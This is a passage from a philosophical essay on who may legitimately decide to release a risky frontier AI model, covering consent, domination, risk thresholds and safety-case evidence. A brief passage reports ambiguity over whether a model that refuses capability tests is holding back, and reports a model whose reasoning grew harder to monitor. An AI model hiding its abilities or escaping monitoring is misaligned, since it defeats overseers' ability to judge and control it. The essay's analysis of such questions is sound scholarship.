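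The comparison also depends on what happens during the year. If the developer does no useful safety work, people die for lack of the medicine and the model is as dangerous as before. If a less careful company releases a similar model, waiting may achieve little. And if Aaronson is right that AI could protect us from other threats, a delay leaves us exposed to them for longer.

Two people could both want the best expected results, agree on every test of the model, and still disagree about releasing it because one of them cares more about future generations. Instrumentalism requires them to choose the better outcome but doesn't specify which outcome is better, or who should decide if they can't agree.

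### Emergencies

Instrumentalists would also set democratic procedures aside if the expected results were good enough. Mittiga makes a related argument about emergencies, based on two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in acceptable ways, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. Governments can normally do both. When they can't, Mittiga puts safety first, because democracy and rights can't last long without it. During the Covid pandemic, for example, democratic governments delayed elections and restricted people's movement without losing their basic legitimacy.

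Mittiga thinks climate change may justify similar measures, but he means this as a warning to act before it becomes that kind of emergency. According to Brinkmann's (2025) review of his later book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, Mittiga makes the related argument that anyone who cares about justice should try to prevent catastrophes that would destroy the conditions for it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter asks a similar question about elected governments that fail to protect people from climate change. She suggests that undemocratic decisions might be legitimate if the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to deal with the threat.

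The emergency argument could be used either to block a release or to force one. Suppose a legislature votes to allow a release, and strong evidence then shows that the model would help terrorists start a pandemic. A safety agency could stop the release against the legislature's wishes, on the ground that many people would otherwise die. Now suppose a pandemic has already begun, the model could speed up work on a vaccine, and most voters oppose its release. The agency could force the release through on the same ground.

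Mittiga suggests limiting emergency power to measures that are necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. In the pandemic, the agency could give the model to a few vaccine laboratories, so a general release would be neither necessary nor proportionate. These limits often favor blocking a release over forcing one, because a government can lift a ban later but can't recall a model that people have already copied. However, a ban can also do irreversible harm if people die waiting for a vaccine.

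He also denies that a government can justify emergency powers by pointing to a danger it created. In 2019, Chile's government imposed military policing and curfews on protests that had grown because of police violence. Mittiga considers this illegitimate, partly because the government itself was the main threat to people's safety. A developer that says it must release a risky model before its rivals do is in a similar position, since it contributes to the competition it uses as a justification. In any case, Mittiga's argument is about governments, which have a duty to keep their citizens safe, and a company can't simply claim the powers that go with that duty.

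The argument is easy to abuse, because the person who declares the emergency is often the one who would gain power from it. Peter's requirement of robust evidence offers some protection. It would exclude many claims about frontier AI on both sides, since experts disagree so much about the danger. Arneson adds that a democracy's failure doesn't show that anything else would do better, just as a market's failure doesn't show that regulation would work.

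### A reason for the people who lose

John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that adding up benefits and harms will convince only the people who come out ahead. Suppose the hypothetical model would save 500 lives a year, and a bystander who gains nothing from it dies in the accident. The developer could show the bystander's family that the expected benefits far exceeded the expected deaths. The family could accept every number and still ask why their relative had to bear the harm.

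Instrumentalists can answer that people have duties to one another. Christopher Wellman, for example, thinks a state may restrict my liberty because this benefits others, whom I have a duty to help. In Arneson's version, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach. The sunbathers have a duty to help, and a few trained lifeguards can organize a rescue that saves everyone without placing an unreasonable burden on anyone. The sunbathers should therefore obey the lifeguards, even though they never chose them and will gain nothing themselves.

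In another of his examples, five people, three of them experienced climbers, must rope themselves together to get down a steep mountain. The other two demand an equal say, but Arneson thinks they have no right to one if their choices would put everybody in greater danger. He stresses that the experienced climbers may overrule these two for the sake of the others on the rope, not just for the two's own good.

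Like Viehoff's doctor on the plane, both examples are strong arguments against a developer that wants to ignore a competent safety board, but weaker ones against bystanders who object to its decisions. The novices share the climb and benefit from the climbers' skill, and the sunbathers are helping people who would otherwise drown. A bystander who might die so that others can have a better chatbot is in neither position.

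The reply is stronger if the model would save lives and the risk to each person is small. If the accident could strike any of 10 million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths gives each of them a 1 in 100 million chance of dying. Refusing to accept a risk that small to help cure other people's diseases might well be selfish. At the fourth reviewer's upper limit, each person's risk would be 1 in a million, and a refusal would be easier to defend.

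But even a selfish refusal wouldn't entitle the developer to overrule it. I may have a duty to give money to a hospital, but the hospital still can't take it from my account. Arneson would reply that somebody should have the power to overrule me if that leads to better results, as states do when they collect taxes. But his argument would justify giving that power to whichever institution uses it best, which is unlikely to be the company selling the model.

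## May a risk be accepted for people who never took part?

While Arneson starts from results, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the people whom a decision puts in danger. He argues that everyone has a prima facie right that others not expose them to risks to their health or property, meaning that the right always counts for something but other considerations can override it.

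Hansson uses a gas leak at a chemical factory to show why counting expected deaths isn't enough. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or they can vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting means 10, so anyone who only minimizes expected deaths must send him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman. The choice is hard because about ten neighbors would probably die in his place. But most people would find the choice much easier if he had volunteered, even though the expected deaths would be the same.

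Few people think the right not to be put at risk is absolute, since even making toast slightly raises the neighbors' risk of dying in a fire. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, says that attempts to define the right run into "notorious puzzles". Robert Nozick raised one of them by asking how small a chance of harm still violates a right. The philosophers who take rights most seriously hold that stealing even a penny violates them. Since they set no minimum size for harms that are certain to happen, they have no obvious way to set a minimum probability for harms that only might. A limit such as the 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues used would therefore need a different basis.

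### When may others override the right?

Hansson allows people to exchange risks. I accept the danger from your driving because you accept the danger from mine. The risks can also come from different activities, as when you live near a factory that makes something I use and I live near one that makes something you use. Hansson reaches this view by correcting two simpler rules. If total benefits could justify any exposure, a factory could poison its neighbors whenever its customers gained enough. If an activity had to benefit each exposed person more than it endangered her, someone with no use for strangers' driving could stop all traffic.

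An exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair. In Hansson's example, the upper class leads a protected life, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So he adds a requirement of justice, that others may put a person at risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Hansson's condition requires developers to justify exposing each particular person to the risk, whereas conventional risk analysis requires them to justify the risk as such. A sound argument that the accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance doesn't justify exposing each person to it.

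Each of the 10 million people at risk in the invented release has a 1 in 100 million chance of dying in the accident. One of them never uses the model, but it leads to a medicine that lowers her chance of dying by 1 in 10 million, ten times the risk she bears. At the fourth reviewer's upper limit, however, her chance of dying in the accident is 1 in a million, ten times the benefit.

The condition doesn't specify how much the "system" includes. If it includes all of modern technology, nearly everyone benefits and nearly any release could pass, but if it includes only this release, many bystanders get nothing. Driving offers some guidance, because a pedestrian can usually become a driver and impose the same risks in return, whereas almost nobody can release a frontier model in response to someone else's. A developer that appeals to the wider system should therefore have to say what bystanders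 get from it and why that is a fair share.

Hansson calls his proposal preliminary, and Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, complains that work on the whole question has not got beyond "philosophical sketches". Hansson thinks a good justification overrides the right without necessarily cancelling it, so a developer could be justified in taking a risk and still owe something to the people it endangered. This point deserves more attention from developers. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what we owe people who suffer severe harm from risky but very beneficial activities. In the invented release, the developer could at least promise to compensate the victims' families, but an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

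### Why not ask everyone?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but would have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so the passengers say no. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked them, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked hardly anyone whether he could risk their lives by releasing GPT-5.

Hansson has given several reasons why informed consent, which doctors need from a patient before an operation, doesn't work for large projects. If every bystander could refuse as a patient can, one person in 10 million could stop a model's release. Nobody could list everyone an accident might kill, so developers wouldn't know whom to ask. And informed consent only lets bystanders respond to a finished proposal, when they might prefer to help design a different one, with a slower release or better safeguards.

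Hansson thinks giving everyone a veto would produce "a society of stalemates", in which anyone could stop someone else from driving or heating their house with coal. But weakening the veto exposes some people to risks they haven't agreed to. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit projects that affect a whole society.

We could ask instead what people would agree to under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes two versions of this approach, in which people choose a social order without knowing what position they will have in it. John Rawls thinks they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thinks they would maximize expected utility. For the release, Harsanyi's rule means comparing the expected deaths with the expected lives saved, which is the calculation Hansson wanted to avoid. Rawls's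 rule is hard to apply because somebody may die whether the board accepts or refuses. Estlund's normative consent doesn't help either, since it concerns duties to obey.

Jukka Varelius, a philosopher whom Häggström cites, defends a collective form of informed consent. He thinks vetoes are sometimes appropriate even for groups. Where they aren't, he thinks each person's power over the decision should depend on what they have at stake. This seems right when the stakes are very unequal, as when one person might die and another would get a slightly better chatbot.

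Giving people power in proportion to their stakes is less helpful when lives are at stake on both sides. Suppose the release would give each of 5,000 patients a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved by a new medicine, for five expected lives saved, and would cause 0.1 expected deaths among the 10 million. If power is proportional to expected gains and losses of life, the patients get 98% of it. If expected deaths are instead 10, the fourth reviewer's limit, the 10 million get two-thirds. So somebody has to decide which reviewer is right before anyone can count the votes. And if people vote for their own interests, the vote just repeats the comparison of total harms and benefits. Torbjörn Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* says that proportional influence fits best with the view that democracy is a way of adding up interests.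 Anyone who accepts Hansson's objection to adding up interests therefore has reason to be wary of proportional influence.

Häggström proposes democratic consent by the whole population. He thinks AI companies need this consent even if their plans succeed, because success would disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025, he wrote that neither condition was met.

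Such an election would be far better than nothing, but it wouldn't be the kind of consent the taxi passengers could have given. The 49% who voted against would bear the same risk as the 51% who voted in favor. Voters could approve a general policy on AI but would rarely get to judge a particular safety case. Elections are also national, and most of the people a catastrophe could kill live in other countries.

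### Deciders, beneficiaries and people at risk

Hansson and Hélène Hermansson developed a model that sorts people by three roles, which can overlap: making the decision, benefiting from it and being exposed to the risk. The method in Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) is to look for troubling combinations of these roles, then weigh risks and benefits for each individual as well as in total.

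Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the model to AI in *Ethical Risk for AI*, using a classification by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. The table shows this classification for the invented release.

| Relationship | How the roles divide | Example from the release |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | One person has all three | A user tries the model on a task that could hurt only herself |
| Paternalism | One party decides for others who benefit and bear the risk | The developer chooses the safeguards for its users |
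| Guarantor | One party decides and bears the risk so that others benefit | The developer promises to pay its users' legal costs |
| Externality | One party decides and benefits while others bear the risk | The developer releases the model, which could kill people who never use it |
| Adjudication | One party decides, another benefits and another bears the risk | A public board decides between the developer and the bystanders |

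Externality is the most worrying relationship here, because people take more risks when others will bear the harm from their mistakes. The incentive is weaker if an accident could also kill the developer's executives, but they would still get a much larger share of the profits than of the risk. Giving the decision to an independent board removes that incentive but makes both the developer and the bystanders dependent on the board, so someone has to be able to hold it to account.

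### Domination

In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tires of Google's self-driving cars and throwing rocks at them. One car had nearly hit a 10-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked whether the family wanted to be part of a "beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the company wronged people like her even though its cars never hurt them.

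Imposing a risk on someone can wrong them even if nothing happens. Suppose a friend plays Russian roulette with the gun pointed at you while you sleep. The gun doesn't fire, and you never find out. Nearly everyone thinks your friend has wronged you, but philosophers disagree about why. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path, which leaves them with fewer safe options even if they never step in one.

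Maheshwari and Nyholm emphasize the power of whoever imposes the risk. They borrow the idea of domination from republican political theory, in which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. Imposing a risk on people dominates them if they depend on the party imposing it, have less power than that party, and can't control or limit what it does. Effective rules that both sides know about can prevent this.

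Douglas and colleagues illustrate the test with robotaxis. A passenger depends on the developer, but she chose to get in, and the developer is accountable to her. Other road users made no such choice. They can campaign for a ban, but otherwise only traffic law limits the risks the developer can expose them to. The developer therefore dominates them but not the passenger. In the invented release, the model's users resemble the passenger and the bystanders resemble the other road users, except that the bystanders may have nothing like traffic law to protect them.

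Douglas and colleagues also think that a developer's ethical responsibilities can keep dependence from turning into domination. This seems too generous, because republicans object to a master's power even when he is kind and takes his responsibilities seriously. Douglas and colleagues are more convincing when they mention regulators and investigators, who can hold a developer to its responsibilities. By this standard, Anthropic's policy offers bystanders limited protection, because the company can rewrite it.

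Domination is a more practical test than consent, since people can control a power together without each having a veto. Bystanders could control a developer through a law they can vote to change, a regulator that can stop a release, and a court that will hear their complaints. But the test doesn't tell us how much risk is acceptable, since even a closely supervised developer might get permission for a reckless release. A developer would therefore have to meet Hansson's condition as well.

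### Who should have a say?

Democratic control requires a way to decide who belongs to the public. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, describe two classic principles for deciding who may vote on laws. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone subject to the resulting law should have a say. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the all-affected principle to a basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and notes that it often conflicts with standard views of political inclusion.

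The all-subjected principle gives a say in a decision to the people who must obey it. A release doesn't order anyone to do anything, so the principle, read literally, gives nobody a say in it, including the people the release might kill. The principle applies more naturally to a law that permits the release, since citizens have to obey that law. But people across the border who face the same danger usually don't have to obey it, so the principle leaves them out. This makes it a poor guide to imposing risks, whatever its merits for ordinary legislation.

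The all-affected principle includes the foreigner, but it is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the deciders choose. If they reject the release, the accident can't affect any bystanders, so we would have to know the decision before we knew who should make it. Robert Goodin avoids this by including everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent version, but that it can no longer set boundaries between groups of voters, which was the principle's original purpose. That is a serious defect when the decision is about a local road, but it matters less for a model that could kill people anywhere, because including everyone seems correct in that case.

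Including people in principle is easier than representing them.

| Group | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle | What representation could do | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the country that permits the release | Included | Included | Let them choose, question and remove whoever decides | Give each of them a veto |
| Adults in other countries | Included if the accident could reach them | Mostly excluded | Let their governments negotiate limits | Help people whose own governments ignore them |
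| Children | Included | Included, though they can't vote | Let guardians or advocates speak for their interests | Let young children check what is said for them |
| Future people | Included if we count those who don't exist yet | Included only for laws that last | Make someone argue for their interests | Let them choose or correct that person |

Adults in other countries are the easiest to include in the decision, because we can ask them what they think. Children are harder to include, but they are already alive and we know a good deal about what they need. They will also live with the results for longer than the people deciding for them. An advocate for future people has nobody to report to, and could mistake their own opinions for those of the people they represent.

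Claiming that future people would or wouldn't consent to a risk doesn't help decide whether it may be accepted. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) finds the same confusion in debates about genetic changes that parents pass on to their children, and concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict those changes. Häggström has come to think that arguments about distant generations are unnecessary, since AI could kill people who are alive now.

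### Choosing for people whose attitudes we don't know

Even a perfect advocate would have to guess how much risk other people are willing to take. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) examines a rule for this from the philosopher Lara Buchak. She thinks that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose as though they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm, which heat would cure, or a pulled muscle, which heat would make intensely painful. Ice would leave him in mild or moderate pain either way. Buchak thinks we should use the ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

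In Buchak's theory, cautious people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Suppose someone can have 5 units of welfare for certain, or toss a coin for 11 units or nothing. The toss yields 5.5 units on average. A cautious person might square the probability of winning, and so value the toss at only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 units and choose the certain 5.

Suppose the coin decides which of two people gets 11 units of welfare and which gets nothing, when both could have had 5 for certain. The toss is sure to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11, but if both are this cautious, neither wants it. A developer could likewise be certain of raising total welfare while imposing a gamble that everyone would refuse.

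In the invented release, caution matters far less than which reviewer is right. The squaring formula treats a person's 1 in 100 million chance of dying as roughly 2 in 100 million, while the reviewers' figures differ by a factor of 100. Caution also doesn't always favor refusal. Mogensen discusses Richard Pettigrew's argument that great caution, combined with the aim of maximizing total welfare, would lead us to prefer human extinction, because a long future might go terribly wrong.

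Buchak's rule can at least be applied to children and foreigners, but Mogensen argues that it doesn't work when our choice affects who will exist. Someone who is never born has no level of welfare, not even zero, so we can't calculate what a gamble is worth to a person who might not be born. Calculating separately for each possible population might avoid this problem, but in Mogensen's example it lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.55 merely because one possible outcome includes an extra person with a life worth living.

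A powerful model would probably change who meets whom, and so who is born. If Mogensen is right, we can't protect most future people by working out which risks they would take. We may still have strong reasons to leave them a good world, but those reasons couldn't depend on their attitudes to risk.

### The costs of refusing

Refusing a project can also harm people who weren't consulted, a point T. M. Scanlon makes in a passage quoted in *Risks and impositions*. Someone who suffers a serious injury has an obvious reason to reject the principle that allowed a risky project, but people who would benefit from the project may have a good reason to reject a stricter principle. If a board refuses the invented release, about five patients die whom the release would have saved. Those patients didn't consent to the refusal, and their families could ask why only the bystanders' consent mattered.

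The right Hansson describes doesn't cover this complaint directly, because it protects people against risks that others create, and the board didn't create the patients' disease. That difference matters somewhat, but not enough to dismiss the families' complaint, because the board is preventing a willing developer from helping willing patients. The patients could also appeal to Hansson's own condition, since a system that let bystanders block every new medicine would hardly work to anyone's advantage, including that of the bystanders, who may get sick too.

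The two complaints are easiest to reconcile when the people who bear the risks also get the benefits. If all 10 million people are equally likely to need the medicine, each stands to gain 50 times what they risk by the developer's figures, but only half what they risk by the fourth reviewer's. If only wealthy patients can get the medicine, the risk is harder to justify to everyone else, even if the developer's figures are right.

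Defenders of a release can also point out that people face many everyday risks they never agreed to. Pedestrians never consented to cars, and banning everything as dangerous as driving would make modern life impossible. This is a good objection to requiring unanimous consent. But drivers typically have to pass a test, carry insurance and obey speed limits that pedestrians can vote to lower, and the police can take a dangerous driver off the road. If the developer in the invented release wants to justify its risk by comparing it with driving, it should have to accept similar controls.

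## Can experts settle the facts and the public settle the values?

Legislators choose a speed limit, and engineers make sure the radar gun measures speed correctly. Many people would like to divide decisions about frontier AI the same way. The public, or a regulator acting for it, would set a risk threshold, a level of probability and severity of harm above which a developer may not release a model. Experts would then judge whether a particular model stays below it.

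This compromise offers something to both sides of the dispute about legitimacy. Experts, who judge evidence best, would assess the evidence, and the people at risk would decide how much risk to bear. The compromise works only if experts can assess the evidence without also deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Thresholds for risk and for capability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) work out how the compromise might operate. A risk threshold might forbid a model that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in a million. They contrast this with a capability threshold, which triggers extra safeguards when a model has a certain ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon.

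Abilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a rough guide to danger. Danger also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society can defend itself. So Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. First, somebody chooses the tolerable risk. Specialists then map how a model's abilities could lead to deaths, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Developers test their models against that level. Because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform these decisions for now but not determine them.

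They think regulators should ideally choose the tolerable risk, partly because regulators have more legitimacy. Regulators also have better incentives, because companies profit from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Setting the limit in advance also stops a company from seeing a risk estimate and then deciding that it is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate, so regulators may have to check the estimate themselves.

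Better incentives are a good reason to prefer regulators, but a regulator that consulted nobody would just be another group of specialists choosing a risk limit. They would also have to choose whether the limit applies to each hazard separately or to all hazards together. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. If a developer could apply a limit of 1 in 10,000 separately to each of ten kinds of accident, it could impose a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 without breaking any rule.

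### Where would the number come from?

One way to find a tolerable level of risk is to look at the risks people already run. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried this in 1969 by comparing accident statistics with estimates of what people gained from each activity. Otway and Cohen (1975) quote his main findings in *Revealed Preferences*. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and the risk they accepted rose roughly with the cube of the benefit. If these findings were laws of human behavior, a regulator could almost calculate the right risk threshold for AI from them.

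Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and got very different numbers. Starr had compared miners' accident rates with their total wages, but miners would earn something even if the work were safe. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work itself, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay, rather than to the cube of pay. In the best-fitting curves, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities in general and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the involuntary curve was based on only three points. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between them was not a constant 1,000. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while another reasonable method gave $100.

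Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept more risk when they can control or avoid it, and Starr had been more cautious about his figures than many who cited him. But better data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because accident records show the risks people put up with, often without knowing the danger or having much choice. Those risks may be greater than people would agree to if asked.

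Britain's Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, made its reasoning public after the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry recommended that it do so. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992, gives these levels for one person's annual risk of death:

| Annual risk | What HSE uses it for | A comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | Work in the riskier parts of mining |
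| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should bear from any large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for a member of the public near a new nuclear power station | A fatal accident at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in 1 million | A broadly acceptable level, below which HSE wouldn't ask for costly improvements | Electrocution at home |

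When a risk falls between the maximum and the broadly acceptable level, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE calls such a risk "tolerable", meaning that people will live with it for the sake of the benefits, provided somebody keeps it under control and tries to lower it.

HSE wrote that final judgments about tolerability "are not matters for experts alone", and left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. But HSE officials chose most of the numbers. They based the limit for workers on the risk people in dangerous jobs already accepted, and divided it by ten for everyone else. They invited comments, published them and revised the document. This gave the public some influence over the values, but much less than if it had settled them itself.

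These limits also wouldn't settle whether the hypothetical release is acceptable. Each person's chance of dying is within HSE's broadly acceptable level, even at the fourth reviewer's upper bound of 1 in a million. But regulators often set a separate "societal" limit for accidents that kill many people at once, and these limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. For such an accident, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under a British limit on transporting dangerous substances, and 1 in a billion is unacceptable under a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations. The developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 is at the British limit and 100,000 times the Swiss one.

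Part of the difference may come from how much people dread large accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit on the probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, so it allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 people but only a 1 in a billion chance of killing 1,000, which is a hundredth as many expected deaths. No test of a model could show whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is that much worse than 100 accidents that kill 10 each.

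### Safety cases without an agreed limit

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that there is no socially agreed risk threshold for frontier AI. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", or using the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its requirements. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a limit, normally derived from the risk that society will tolerate. Khlaaf and West complain that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set targets instead, and that developers promise in other frameworks to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining the term.

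Khlaaf and West appeal to Starr, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He saw letting experts also make the decision as a sign of autocracy. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, the same figure that HSE later chose for the public.

The charge fits Anthropic's August report fairly well, since the company had no outside limit to compare its verdict of "low" with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) suggests that such a limit might matter. In its survey of national security professionals, 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe (at least 10 million deaths) at or above the level at which they would stop supporting the pursuit of American leadership in AI. These respondents don't represent the public, but their answers show that people can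 state a limit and think that developers have already reached it.

Khlaaf and West are less convincing about history. They say older American safety limits came mostly from broad democratic deliberation, but their leading example is an engineer recommending a number. HSE admits that before the Sizewell inquiry, people in Britain tended to regard industrial risk as a matter for experts. AI developers are failing to meet a good standard, but other industries met it late and only in part.

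### How sure is sure enough?

Even if a legislature sets a threshold after proper debate, experts still have to decide how much evidence to require before they say that a model is below it. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that decisions like this are partly ethical. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

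It can be put as a formula. Suppose that wrongly accepting a safety case costs *L*, wrongly rejecting one costs *B*, and a reviewer's confidence that the model is safe is *p*. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − *p*)*L*, and the expected cost of rejecting is *pB*. Accepting is better only when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If *L* is 9 and *B* is 1, the reviewer should accept the case only with more than 90% confidence. If *L* is 99 and *B* is still 1, the threshold rises to 99%. A case that deserves 95% confidence therefore passes in the first situation and fails in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

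In the invented release, expected deaths are 0.1 if the developer's argument is sound and 10 if it is unsound. If the benefits are worth one expected death, wrongly accepting the argument causes a net loss of 10 − 1 = 9 and wrongly rejecting it causes a net loss of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so acceptance requires about 91% confidence that the argument is sound. If the benefits are worth only 0.2 expected deaths, the losses are 9.8 and 0.1, and acceptance requires about 99% confidence. Two reviewers could both have 95% confidence in the argument and give opposite verdicts because one of them thinks the model is more useful.

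The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes between treating values as evidence and using them to decide how much evidence to require. An executive who believes a model is safe because a delay would be expensive is treating values as evidence, which Douglas calls a direct role. A reviewer who asks for more tests because 1,000 people could die gives values an indirect role. Douglas thinks that scientists weighing evidence should avoid the direct role but can't avoid the indirect one.

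### Choices inside the tests

Douglas found that researchers face similar value choices well before the final verdict, so the public may not be able to supply all the values at that point. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about which of the same slides of liver tissue showed tumors. Counting the doubtful slides as tumors makes a regulator more likely to restrict a harmless chemical but less likely to allow a dangerous one.

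*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a close parallel in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a task in a test of its abilities, nobody can be sure whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted these refusals as if the model had succeeded at the task. This was cautious, because it risks overestimating a dangerous ability rather than missing one. OpenAI disclosed this scoring method but didn't identify it as a choice about which error to prefer, and no rule required it to.

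How testers count refusals can decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 50 and refuses 30. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes, 20% if they count as failures, and about 29% if they are left out. If the capability threshold is 40%, the model needs extra safeguards only when refusals count as successes, as they do under OpenAI's rule.

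Testers also have to decide when to stop. If a model does nothing dangerous in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence. These results apply after release only if the trials resemble real use. More trials cost money and delay the benefits of release, so whoever stops at 30,000 has decided that the extra confidence isn't worth the expense and delay.

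Even counting deaths requires a choice. HSE notes that a fatal cancer caused by radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years, and a fatal accident by about 35. It mostly counts the two deaths equally, but says that one could weight the cancer death at 15/35, or about 0.43. That would cut the estimated risk of death from cancer by more than half, though the facts about the power station would be the same. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover harm to users and harm by criminals but exclude harm to workers whom AI replaces, many of whom would disagree with that exclusion.

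Better science can narrow some of these choices. If researchers could reliably tell when a model is holding back, they wouldn't need a rule for refusals. But Martino Lena also reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor and released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. Further research could show how much of its ability to monitor Astra OpenAI had lost, but not whether releasing the model justified that loss.

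### Could experts just report their uncertainty?

Perhaps experts don't need to accept or reject anything. The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks they can keep moral and political values out of their findings by stating their uncertainty carefully, as he says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Instead of calling a model safe, reviewers could say that it did nothing dangerous in 3,000 trials and, if it behaves the same way after release, will probably do something dangerous less than once in 1,000 uses. With enough qualifications, almost nobody could dispute the statement, and the public could then apply its own values to it.

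Rudner had already answered a simpler version of this reply, which was that scientists should only report probabilities. A scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the claim that the probability is 95%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Reviewers can make their statements safer by giving a range, but a range wide enough to be beyond dispute may be useless. "Somewhere between zero and 1 in 10" would not help anyone decide on the release. Stephen John argues in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims, and that the objection from inductive risk applies to its work too.

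The biggest difficulty for safety cases is that the reviewers' conclusion would hold only if the model behaves the same way after release. The fourth reviewer doubted exactly that, and it is a very technical question. By treating it as a condition, the reviewers would leave the hardest factual problem to the people least able to solve it.

Betz's advice is still useful. METR largely followed it in October, when it kept its best guess about the risk separate from its doubts about Anthropic's evidence. A reader who cares a lot about rare disasters could draw a different conclusion from the same review. Reporting uncertainty this way leaves much of the final decision to others, but it does much less to address the choices experts made while testing, unless they list those too.

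### Could the public set the burden of proof?

The public could set the burden of proof as well as the threshold. Criminal law already works roughly like this. The law sets the standard of reasonable doubt, and jurors apply it to the evidence. They don't each decide how bad it would be to convict an innocent person and adjust the standard to match.

For Koessler and colleagues, setting the threshold includes deciding how to balance wrongly allowing a dangerous model against wrongly stopping a safe one. They recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm would be serious or irreversible. A regulator could require 99% confidence that the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people is below 1 in a million. It could also set a minimum number of trials and require testers to count ambiguous results against the developer.

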